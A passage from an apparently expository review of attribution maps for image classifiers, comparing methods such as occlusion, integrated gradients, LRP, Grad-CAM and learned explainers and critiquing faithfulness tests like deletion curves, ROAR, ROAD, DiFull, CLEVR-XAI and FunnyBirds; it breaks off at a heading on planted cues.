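The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for inputs between 0 and 2, shows how a linear proxy's accuracy depends on the range it is fitted to. At x = 2, the plain gradient gives the flat proxy g(x) = 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but off by 1 at x = 0. The straight line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is 0.25 + 0.5x. Its error never exceeds 0.25, but it reaches 0.25 at x = 2, where the flat proxy is exact.

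Some methods can still be better than others for a given purpose, despite the theorem. The neighbourhood where a method fits poorly might consist of images that no camera would produce, and the poor fit would then hardly matter. But the theorem does mean that anyone who calls a map faithful has to say which changes to the image it is faithful for.

### Which changes favour which methods

Han and colleagues tested explanation methods on small neural networks trained on tables of life expectancy and credit data. For 100 test records, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. If a method is good, altering these features should change the prediction very little.

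In tests that replaced features with zero, the masking methods LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion performed best, together with integrated gradients and gradient × input. In tests that added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient performed best. The same split appeared when the top-ranked features were altered. The type of change used in a test can therefore determine which method performs best. The experiment did not include convolutional networks or photographs, but the same reasoning applies to them.

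Han and colleagues recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous inputs because, when the network is itself linear, with S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, these methods return the weights wᵢ, while the other five return the products wᵢxᵢ. As in the investment example, the weights are slopes and the products are contributions. Finding the regions that drove a decision requires contributions, so the recommendation doesn't suit that purpose.

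### Why DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM don't fit

A fitted proxy depends only on the network's outputs or their slopes, so two networks that compute the same function must get the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, and DeepLIFT lacks it. Two small networks illustrate the problem:

- f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The functions f and g give identical outputs whenever x₂ is zero or more. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of f, but 2 and −1 to the inputs of g. No loss computed from the outputs alone could produce both sets of attributions.

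Lundberg and Lee included DeepLIFT in their family of linear explanations. The two papers are consistent because DeepLIFT's contributions have the form of a weighted sum but don't come from fitting that sum to the network. DeepLIFT can still give the same result as a fitted proxy, as it does in the bias-free ReLU networks where it matches gradient × input.

Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM for another reason. They count it among the methods that earlier theoretical work found to produce maps independent of the model. That description seems too strong, since Grad-CAM highlighted the correct animal in the picture of the dog and the cat. But Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it couldn't recover even a linear network with negative weights.

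### Networks that learn to explain

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new proxy model for every image. A learned explainer is a second network trained to produce maps for the classifier. Most of the computation happens during training, so the network can then explain a new image in a single forward pass.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes Ra-NEM, an explainer that scores each pixel using the internal activity of a fixed classifier. Training keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest and runs the classifier on the result. The explainer then adjusts its scores to keep the probability of the original class high. Because k changes at random, the explainer has to learn to rank all the pixels, not just find one best region.

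After training on 10,000 ImageNet photographs per classifier, Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds to make a map, compared with 0.092 for integrated gradients and 12.8 for RISE. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing and inserting pixels in each map's order of importance. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422 and integrated gradients 0.374. But Ra-NEM had an advantage because it had trained on essentially the same measure. It also came only fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. The researchers attribute this mainly to Ra-NEM predicting a map without checking it against the classifier's output for that image, so it sometimes focuses on the wrong areas.

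Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, also train an explainer on pixel removal and insertion, but offer a partial remedy for this problem. A few optional backward passes through the classifier can adjust the explainer's finished map to the image. They also warn that explainers trained to imitate another attribution method may adopt its biases.

Some other designs are less closely connected to the classifier. *P-TAME* (2025) builds its maps from the internal features of a separate, auxiliary CNN. This lets it explain classifiers of any architecture, but if the classifier relies on a texture that the auxiliary network doesn't represent, the explainer has few useful features to build the map from.

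*Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues, 2024) presents DAX, a method that trains two extra networks for each image. Like LIME, DAX hides random segments of the image and records the classifier's outputs. A student network learns to reproduce these outputs, while a mask network learns which pixels the student needs. DAX requires no access to the classifier's internals, and it can capture nonlinear relationships that LIME's linear model misses. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on overlap with marked objects, a deletion test and human ratings.

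But the mask network's training signal comes only through the student, not through the classifier itself. If the student reproduces the classifier's outputs by using the wolf's ears while the classifier uses the snow, the map will highlight the ears. Randomly hiding parts of the image makes this less likely, as it does for LIME, but LIME's coefficients can be inspected. The student is another neural network, so someone who doubts the map would have to explain the student too.

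Each value in an occlusion map is a measured change in the classifier's output, but a learned explainer predicts its map, so the map can be wrong. The risk of error is probably greatest for images unlike those the explainer was trained on, which are also the ones where people most need to know what the classifier did. Hiding the highlighted region and running the classifier once more would expose some of these errors with little extra computation.

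## Testing faithfulness by deleting pixels

If a map marks the regions that drove a network's decision, hiding those regions should make the class score fall quickly. Researchers use this test to evaluate every kind of map, including those from occlusion, gradients and proxy models. The test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which regions the network should use. But it alters the image, so it has many of the same problems as occlusion maps.

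### Occlusion as the yardstick

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) lists four ways to evaluate an explanation. Researchers can compare a proxy model's outputs with the network's, compare an explanation with a direct measurement of what it is supposed to show, check whether the explanation exposes a known bias, or ask people to judge it.

An attribution map makes no predictions to compare with the network's, so it usually has to be checked against a direct measurement. Gilpin and colleagues suggest hiding each part of the image in turn, recording how much the output changes, and checking how closely a map that takes less computation matches the result. They call this "completeness on a substitute task", using "completeness" to mean that the explanation describes the network accurately, not that the attributions add up to the output.

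Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps from Grad-CAM and other methods with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means unrelated orders.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (a version of excitation backpropagation) | 0.220 |
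| CAM (Grad-CAM's predecessor) | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

*Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization* concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. Its results support a weaker claim, since the table leaves out the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and even the highest correlation with the occlusion maps is low. Guided backpropagation more likely scores lower because it lacks class information than because its fine lines can't match a smooth occlusion map, since Guided Grad-CAM contains the same fine lines and has the highest correlation.

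The occlusion map is also an imperfect standard for comparison, because it depends on the size of the patch. For their illustrative occlusion maps, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 pixels based on appearance, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Occlusion misses duplicated evidence, such as the two wheels of a bicycle, so a map that credits both wheels would score lower for differing from the occlusion map.

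### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test, also called pixel flipping, hides more and more of the image instead of one region at a time:

1. Rank the pixels or regions by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one with a fill, run the network and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the next one as well, keep the earlier ones hidden, and continue until the whole image is hidden.
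4. Plot the probabilities and calculate the area under the curve.

According to *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), a smaller area means that the explanation was better at identifying the relevant features. Suppose two maps rank the same four regions differently:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
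| Map B's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines connect the points. Map A scores better because deleting its top-ranked region lowers the probability by 0.5, while deleting map B's top-ranked region lowers it by only 0.1.

The deletion test uses only the order of the attributions. A map that gives the regions values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same score as one that gives them 100, 3, 2 and 1. A good result therefore doesn't show that the values are the right size or that they add up to the output. Sensitivity-n, which compares the summed attributions with the measured drops, is stricter in this respect.

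The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and reveals the regions in order of importance. A larger area under the score curve is better, because a good map should restore the class score quickly. With the same fill, insertion produces the same images as deleting the least important regions first. With four regions, for instance, the first insertion step shows only the top region, and so does deleting the other three.

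The deletion and insertion tests often use different fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* follows Petsiuk and colleagues in using black for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. It then subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get a single score.

### Does the test favour occlusion?

Deletion tests and occlusion maps both measure how a classifier's output changes when part of an image is removed, so the test may seem biased towards occlusion. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing every map with a random deletion order and with the best order a brute-force search can find. It notes that this best order is also a valid explanation and is related to occlusion.

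A simple version of the search hides each region in turn, keeps hidden the one with the largest effect, and repeats this with the remaining regions until all are hidden. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. The first round produces an ordinary occlusion map. If the map and the test use the same regions, fill and output, no other map can produce a larger drop at the first step.

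But occlusion can lose its advantage after that step. Suppose a photograph has four regions, two with a bicycle wheel and two with background, and the score is 1 while either wheel is visible and 0 once both are hidden. Hiding any single region changes nothing, so occlusion gives all four a value of zero and the deletion order is random. The average area over all possible orders is 0.71. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT credit both wheels, so they rank the wheels first and get an area of 0.375. If the score is 1 only when both wheels are visible, all three methods rank the wheels first and get 0.125.

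The test therefore favours methods that account for the joint effect of several regions, as Shapley values do, rather than occlusion maps in general.

Using the same fill for the map and the test is a more serious source of bias. If grey squares confuse the network, they can affect an occlusion map and the test in the same way, and the map then scores well for predicting the confusion. Blücher and colleagues measured this bias by computing Shapley values with four different fills and testing each version with all four. Matching fills gave the best score, with one negligible exception. A mismatch lowered the score by at most about 0.07, on a scale where a random map scores 0 and a perfect one 1. This drop is small compared with the Shapley values' total scores of 0.40 to 0.47.

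### Pixels that only confuse the network

A class score can fall quickly even when the image still contains evidence for the class. Samek and colleagues ran the deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. They filled in the deleted pixels with simple inpainting to avoid obvious artefacts. The score initially fell by far the fastest with integrated gradients, but then levelled off.

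Samek and colleagues connect this pattern with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network. Changing a few well-chosen pixels can disrupt the network's calculation while the object remains plainly visible. They report that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

Judging a map by the first few deleted pixels is therefore risky. The early drop is a real change in the network's output, so integrated gradients did find pixels the network is sensitive to. But the drop would mislead someone who wants to know which regions supplied the evidence. Insertion gives some protection, because pixels whose removal merely disrupts the calculation are unlikely to restore the class when only they are visible.

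The fill can also make a bad deletion order look good. In Wang and Wang's experiment, deleting scattered random pixels at first scored better than following Grad-CAM's order. They included several attribution methods to demonstrate this flaw, not to rank them.

The fill can change the size of one method's lead over another even when it doesn't change which one wins. A paper that reports a single fill can therefore make the same two methods look far apart or nearly equal. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* compared three fills on ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. RISE led integrated gradients by 0.128 when random noise replaced the pixels (0.266 against 0.138), but by only 0.038 when blur did (0.198 against 0.160).

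### When the evidence is spread out

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small CNN to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. They tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with blur.

| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
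| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

The random order clearly did better than both maps at deletion but worse at insertion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease across its surface, so deleting one compact area leaves most of those signs visible. They consider insertion more informative for these images and conclude that the maps are faithful.

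Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Deleting scattered pixels disturbs the texture of the whole leaf, which could confuse the network even if Grad-CAM had found the most important area. But Grad-CAM's area may also not be especially important. A better control would delete randomly placed areas of the same size and shape as Grad-CAM's. If deleting Grad-CAM's areas lowered the score more, scattering would probably be why the random order succeeded.

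The insertion result only weakly supports the maps. A random order already reached 0.902, so the best map improved on chance by only 0.03. A preference for insertion would also be more convincing if the researchers had stated it before seeing that deletion gave the opposite result.

### Retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem of unfamiliar images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

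1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the procedure for other percentages.

If the map highlighted the useful pixels, the new network should perform badly. Its errors can't come from the fill being unfamiliar, because its training images contained the same fill.

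An ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 77% of ImageNet images correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to about 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached about 64%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered images, not because information was missing.

Under ROAR, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ordering of the pixels. Only some methods that average over many noisy copies of the image, including a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, did clearly better.

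But ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises bicycles by the front wheel and ignores the back one. A faithful map marks the front wheel, so ROAR removes it from every picture. The new network then learns to use the back wheel and remains accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. ROAR measures whether a map marks all the information a network could learn from, but a faithful map only has to show what the original network uses.

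The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks a dog precisely, replacing those pixels leaves a grey silhouette of the dog, which the new network can learn to recognise. A more accurate outline could then produce a worse score. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, because each combination of attribution method and percentage of pixels removed needs its own network.

### Hiding the outline

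In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape, or silhouette, of the removed area strongly affects deletion tests, separately from the values of the removed pixels. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), keeps the original network and makes the removed area harder to recognise.

ROAD sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some of those neighbours may also be missing, so it solves for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations, then adds a little noise. The filled-in pixels blend into their surroundings, without the sharp edge that a grey patch would leave. Because ROAD needs no retraining, it saves up to 99% of the computation that ROAR requires. It also made results more consistent between tests that delete the most important pixels first and tests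 that delete the least important first.

However, ROAD's fill removes more information for some maps than for others. Averaging the neighbours of isolated pixels restores almost the same colours, while filling a connected area loses the details inside it. Grainy gradient maps may therefore score worse than smooth Grad-CAM maps partly because deleting pixels in the order they give removes less information.

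Another option is to train a network on images with missing parts from the start, as Brocki and Chung (2023) do in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. Researchers can then test every attribution method, at every percentage of deleted pixels, on the same network. The objection to ROAR still applies if this network replaces an existing one just for the test, but not if it is the network people actually use.

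Some networks already tolerate a cheap fill, as Blücher and colleagues found for one of their two ResNet-50s.

### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher and colleagues ran the deletion test in 40 versions on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet-50s. In each version, they ranked five backward methods and a random order. They deleted regions both from most to least influential and from least to most influential.

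Deleting the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the least influential first produced 23. The top-ranked method could also change. Integrated gradients ranked ahead of LRP and the plain gradient when the test deleted the most influential regions first and filled them with patches from training images. With diffusion as the fill, LRP ranked first and integrated gradients last of the three. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could choose a version of the test in which it wins.

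Much of this disagreement depends on how well the network can still classify images that contain the fill. The reliability score for fills, which is the average probability of the original class as random regions are deleted, is also the area under the curve for a random order. Suppose this area is 0.2 because the fill quickly disrupts the network's predictions. Deleting the most influential regions first can then lower the area by at most 0.2, even with a perfect map, which leaves little room to tell good maps from bad ones. Deleting the least influential regions first leaves more room, because it can raise the area by up to 0.8. With a more reliable fill and a random area of 0.7, the first order can lower the area by up to 0.7, while the second can raise it by at most 0.3.

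In the experiments, too, the random order consistently beat established methods in both directions when the fills were unreliable. The rankings for deleting the most influential regions first agreed completely when the fills were reliable.

The researchers therefore combine the two directions in a score called the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = area when deleting the least influential first − area when deleting the most influential first

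In the earlier example, suppose that reversing map A's order gives an area of 0.65 and reversing map B's gives 0.50. Map A then scores 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, and map B scores 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, no better than chance. The random area cancels out, and the best possible score is 1 with any fill. (One formula in the first version of the paper labels the two directions the wrong way round. A good map has a small area when the most influential regions go first and a large one when they go last.)

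The combined score reduced the number of rankings to 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. It was also more stable for individual methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 when the two directions were scored separately.

This prevents researchers from choosing a convenient version of the test, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. All 40 versions measure a network's response to pictures with missing parts, so they could share an error. The combined score also gives as much weight to finding unimportant regions as to finding important ones. Deleting the most influential regions first, with a reliable fill, is a more direct test of what drove a decision.

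### Which methods did best

Blücher and colleagues then compared a wider set of methods on the standard ResNet-50, with 25 regions per image. The table gives the combined score, with classical inpainting as the fill. It also gives the improvement over a random order when the most influential regions are deleted first, with diffusion as the fill. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Combined score | Improvement over random with diffusion |
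|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.47 with matching fill, 0.40 with the worst mismatch | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Single-region occlusion | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Adding one region to a fully hidden image | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Blücher and colleagues' conclusion that occlusion-based attributions are significantly more faithful than pixel-based ones holds for Shapley values on the combined score. But LRP did slightly better than single-region occlusion in both columns, needs only one backward pass, and, with diffusion, did about as well as Shapley values. The results therefore support using more computation on combinations of regions, but they don't show that hiding regions one at a time is better than every backward method.

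The low scores for gradient × input and integrated gradients may partly reflect how the researchers tested them. They averaged the attributions within each region, which covers about 2,000 pixels when a 224 × 224 image is divided into 25 regions, so positive and negative values can cancel out. The plain gradient avoids this problem because its maps use absolute values. When the researchers used absolute values for the other two methods as well, the combined score rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for gradient × input but only from 0.23 to 0.24 for integrated gradients. They also tested integrated gradients with only one baseline, an input of zeros.

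The comparison left out DeepLIFT, and we can't reliably infer how it would have scored from the results for integrated gradients or LRP. DeepLIFT often produces maps similar to those of integrated gradients, and it matches some forms of LRP in networks without biases. But ResNet-50 has biases, and LRP and integrated gradients got very different scores here.

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) included DeepLIFT in *Benchmarking Explanation Methods for Mental State Decoding with Deep Learning Models*. Their networks identified people's mental states from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers tested faithfulness by hiding the parts of the data that each explanation ranked highest. Methods that estimate contributions, such as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, were generally more faithful than methods that measure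 sensitivity, such as the plain gradient.

The more faithful explanations agreed less well with standard analyses of the same brain data. A network can use a different part of the signal from the one neuroscientists would look for, so this doesn't count against the explanations.

The fMRI result is the opposite of the ResNet-50 result, where the plain gradient did slightly better than integrated gradients. The two studies used different data, networks and ways of grouping features, so DeepLIFT's success on brain scans is only weak evidence that it would work well on photographs.

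More recent results also favour LRP over plain gradients. *Playing the Network Backward* tested a vision transformer on 565 ImageNet photographs, measuring the area over the first 20% of deletions. Lower values are better:

| Method | Area over the first 20% of deletions |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted for transformers) | 6.43 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 6.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 |
| The paper's own routing rule | 7.48 |
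| KernelSHAP with 80 superpixels | 7.50 |
| Plain gradient | 8.08 |

LRP rules also scored best in the deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so it can't rank those pixels for deletion. Its poor result is consistent with the earlier success of Shapley values, because that comparison used 25 regions and didn't require a ranking of individual pixels.

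The settings may also have affected this table, because the researchers chose them for how well each map covered the object, not for its deletion score. The paper's own routing rule put 71% of its attribution on the object, compared with 64% for AttnLRP, yet AttnLRP did better at deletion. When the researchers chose settings for faithfulness instead, the routing rule improved to 6.78, but AttnLRP still scored better. They suggest that focusing more sharply on the object can remove evidence outside it that the network uses.

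### Maps trained for the test

If a good map is defined by a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve, a computer can search for a map with both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this with Ra-NEM, a learned explainer that ranks all the pixels of an image.

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and measuring the whole curve one pixel at a time would take a separate run for each. The researchers prove that a random sample of points on the curve gives a good estimate of the area under it. If the output lies between 0 and 1, about 185 points are enough to estimate the area to within 0.1 with at least 95% probability. During training, they use only six random points per image and rely on the errors averaging out over many images.

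They also show that a single ranking can be the best at every step only if the best set of two pixels contains the best single pixel, the best set of three contains the best two, and so on. Real networks can violate this condition. Suppose region X alone gives a dog a score of 0.6, while Y and Z give 0.2 each. Together, Y and Z show the whole face and give 0.9, but X with either of them gives only 0.7. The best single region is X, but the best pair is Y and Z, so no single ranking can show both. The researchers acknowledge that the condition is arguably unrealistic for many networks, but Ra-NEM can still learn a compromise.

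Besides the areas under the curves, the researchers measured how much of the image has to turn black before the network changes its prediction:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% |

On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM also beat RISE and integrated gradients with all three fills tested (noise, black and blur). The researchers take its results as evidence that the method generalises. But Ra-NEM was trained with the same three fills, and the test in the table uses black, so neither result shows how it would perform with a fill it hadn't seen in training. A test with diffusion would be more informative, because Ra-NEM might have learned which pixels confuse the network when they are blackened or blurred.

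Training on both deletion and insertion makes some of these shortcuts less useful, because the highest-ranked pixels also have to restore the class. But a better score is weaker evidence that a map is faithful if the map was optimised on the test. This also applies to Schinagl and colleagues' explainer.

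## Testing maps against known answers and altered networks

In a deletion test, researchers have to infer from altered images which regions mattered. They can avoid this by controlling in advance which parts of an image can affect the output, then checking where a map assigns attribution. They can also alter the network instead of the image and check whether the map changes.

### Grids with disconnected cells

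One simple test joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explains the logit of one class. The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

L = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. However, the network processes the whole grid, so the other photographs may also affect the logit. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) gives an example with two kinds of dog, in which features of one dog affect the logit for the other. A map that highlights both dogs scores below 1 even though it describes the network correctly.

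Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, in which only one photograph can affect the logit:

1. Pass each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately.
2. Give each photograph its own copy of the layers that turn features into class scores.
3. Explain a logit from one of these copies.

Any attribution outside that copy's photograph is wrong by construction. Blacking out the other three photographs would give a weaker guarantee, because a network can still respond to a black area's shape and position. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to expose methods that mark typical features of the class whether or not the logit depends on them.

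They used ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and made 2,000 maps per method for each type of grid. Their main networks were VGG19 and ResNet152, and five other CNNs gave similar results. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), used the smaller VGG11 and ResNet18.

| Method, applied to its usual layer | Result on DiFull | Reason |
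|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Near-perfect | The slope for a disconnected photograph is zero |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel patch, stride 8 | Good | Hiding a disconnected photograph can't change the logit |
| Grad-CAM | Credits both photographs of the repeated class | Each filter has one weight for the whole grid |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | Poor | Pixels outside the right photograph share masks with pixels inside it |

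Occlusion's remaining errors come from patches that cover the border between two photographs, because the pixels on both sides then receive the same value. The result for RISE partly reflects the scoring method, because irrelevant pixels in its maps have nonzero values. If pixels in the correct photograph have a value of 0.6 and those in the other three have 0.4, the map ranks them correctly but scores only 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.33, unless the average is subtracted first.

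Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but it would assign zero to a photograph with no connection to the logit, because it passes contributions back along the network's connections. This result depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can make LRP give high attributions to pixels that have no influence, and the same can happen with DeepLIFT. The earlier functions f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal whenever x₂ is zero or more, so f − g is always zero for such inputs. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT nevertheless assigns −0.5 to x₁ and +0.5 to x₂, while occlusion assigns zero to both.

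DiFull is a coarse test, because a map that coloured the whole of the correct photograph evenly would get a perfect score without showing which part of it mattered. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful method.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, while a pixel-level gradient map is computed through the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier. To compare methods fairly, they split the network in two, treated the first part's output as the input, and applied every method to the second part. They did this with splits at the input pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

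On ordinary grids, with nothing disconnected, most backward methods did badly at the input pixels. Their positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, however, integrated gradients and gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did badly at earlier layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from the layer where people apply it. Occlusion also improved at later layers, where it hides parts of feature maps instead of pixels.

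LRP scored well at every layer, but only when its γ-rule strongly favoured positive contributions. With γ at 0.01 or below, the maps located the photograph poorly. Rao and colleagues think a high γ works because it preserves the signs of the last layer's attributions down to the pixels. The map then keeps the last layer's good localisation but omits the negative contributions inside the network.

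Blurring a finished map can help as much as changing the layer. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the pixels, blurred with a window 257 pixels wide, outscored Grad-CAM at the last layer on a 448 by 448 pixel grid of photographs. Positive and negative values in the noisy map apparently cancel out over the wrong photographs and add up to a positive total over the right one. A noisy map can therefore still contain information, but a blur this wide removes the fine detail that is the main reason for making a pixel-level map. The benefit also depends on the network. Blurring gradient × input worked on VGG19 but not on a version with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the values between layers.

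### Questions about synthetic scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek leave the network intact and use questions about images to determine what a map should highlight. Each of their 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 computer-generated shapes on a grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a good map should highlight only that sphere. The test has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several. The network combines a four-layer CNN with layers that process the question, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

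The table shows average scores for the simple questions that the network answered correctly. "Mass" is the share of the attribution that falls on the object. "Rank" is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall on the object, where the number of top-ranked pixels equals the number of pixels in the object.

| Method | Mass on the target object | Rank on the target object | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
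| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method on these questions and reported the best, so the scores show what a method can achieve rather than what a user should expect. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with the dataset's average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. The average colour is close to the grey of the background, so the background gets almost no attribution, whether or not the network uses it. This partly explains the 0.97 for "any object". The lower score for the target object is more informative, because the baseline doesn't help distinguish one object from another.

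Object size also affects the scores. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and Grad-CAM's from 0.09 to 0.29. Grad-CAM's coarse map spreads beyond small objects, which lowers its score even if the map's centre is in the right place.

The known answer is less certain than in DiFull, because the network could use something other than the target. Arras and colleagues mention that shadows might reveal an object's shape, so they repeated the test with questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The scores were almost the same, at 0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for the plain gradient. Treating the target object as the correct answer therefore seems reasonable for simple questions.

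### Birds with removable parts

Outlines show where an object is but not how much each of its parts contributes. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To measure a beak's importance, the researchers render the same scene without it and record the drop in the logit. This needs no fill, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network.

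For each method, they added up the attribution within each part and compared the order of the five totals with the order of the measured drops. If ρ is the average rank correlation, the score is

SD = ½ + ρ/2

so 1 means the same order and 0.5 means no relationship.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
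| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On ResNet-50, even the highest of these scores corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18. The methods did better at simpler tasks. When the task was to find enough of the important parts without also marking unimportant ones, integrated gradients scored 0.95 on VGG16 and 0.86 on ResNet-50. LIME scored 0.91 and 0.86, but the researchers left it out of the importance comparison because their version only marks regions as important or not. Another task compared the maps for two species that each shared two parts with the bird in the picture. Guessing would give more attribution to the right parts in about 50% of the comparisons. Integrated gradients did so in 91 to 98%, while Grad-CAM ranged from 93% on VGG16 to 48% on the vision transformer.

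Hesse and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak importance scores. The methods may be unable to convey how much each region matters, or a single number per region may be too simple to describe the network. The second is a real possibility because the drops are measured by removing one part at a time, which is itself a form of occlusion and misses duplicated evidence. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one causes little drop, so a map that highlights both gets a poor score. An occlusion map made by removing whole parts in the same way would get a perfect score by definition. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement treats the parts as if the network processed them separately.

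### Planted cues

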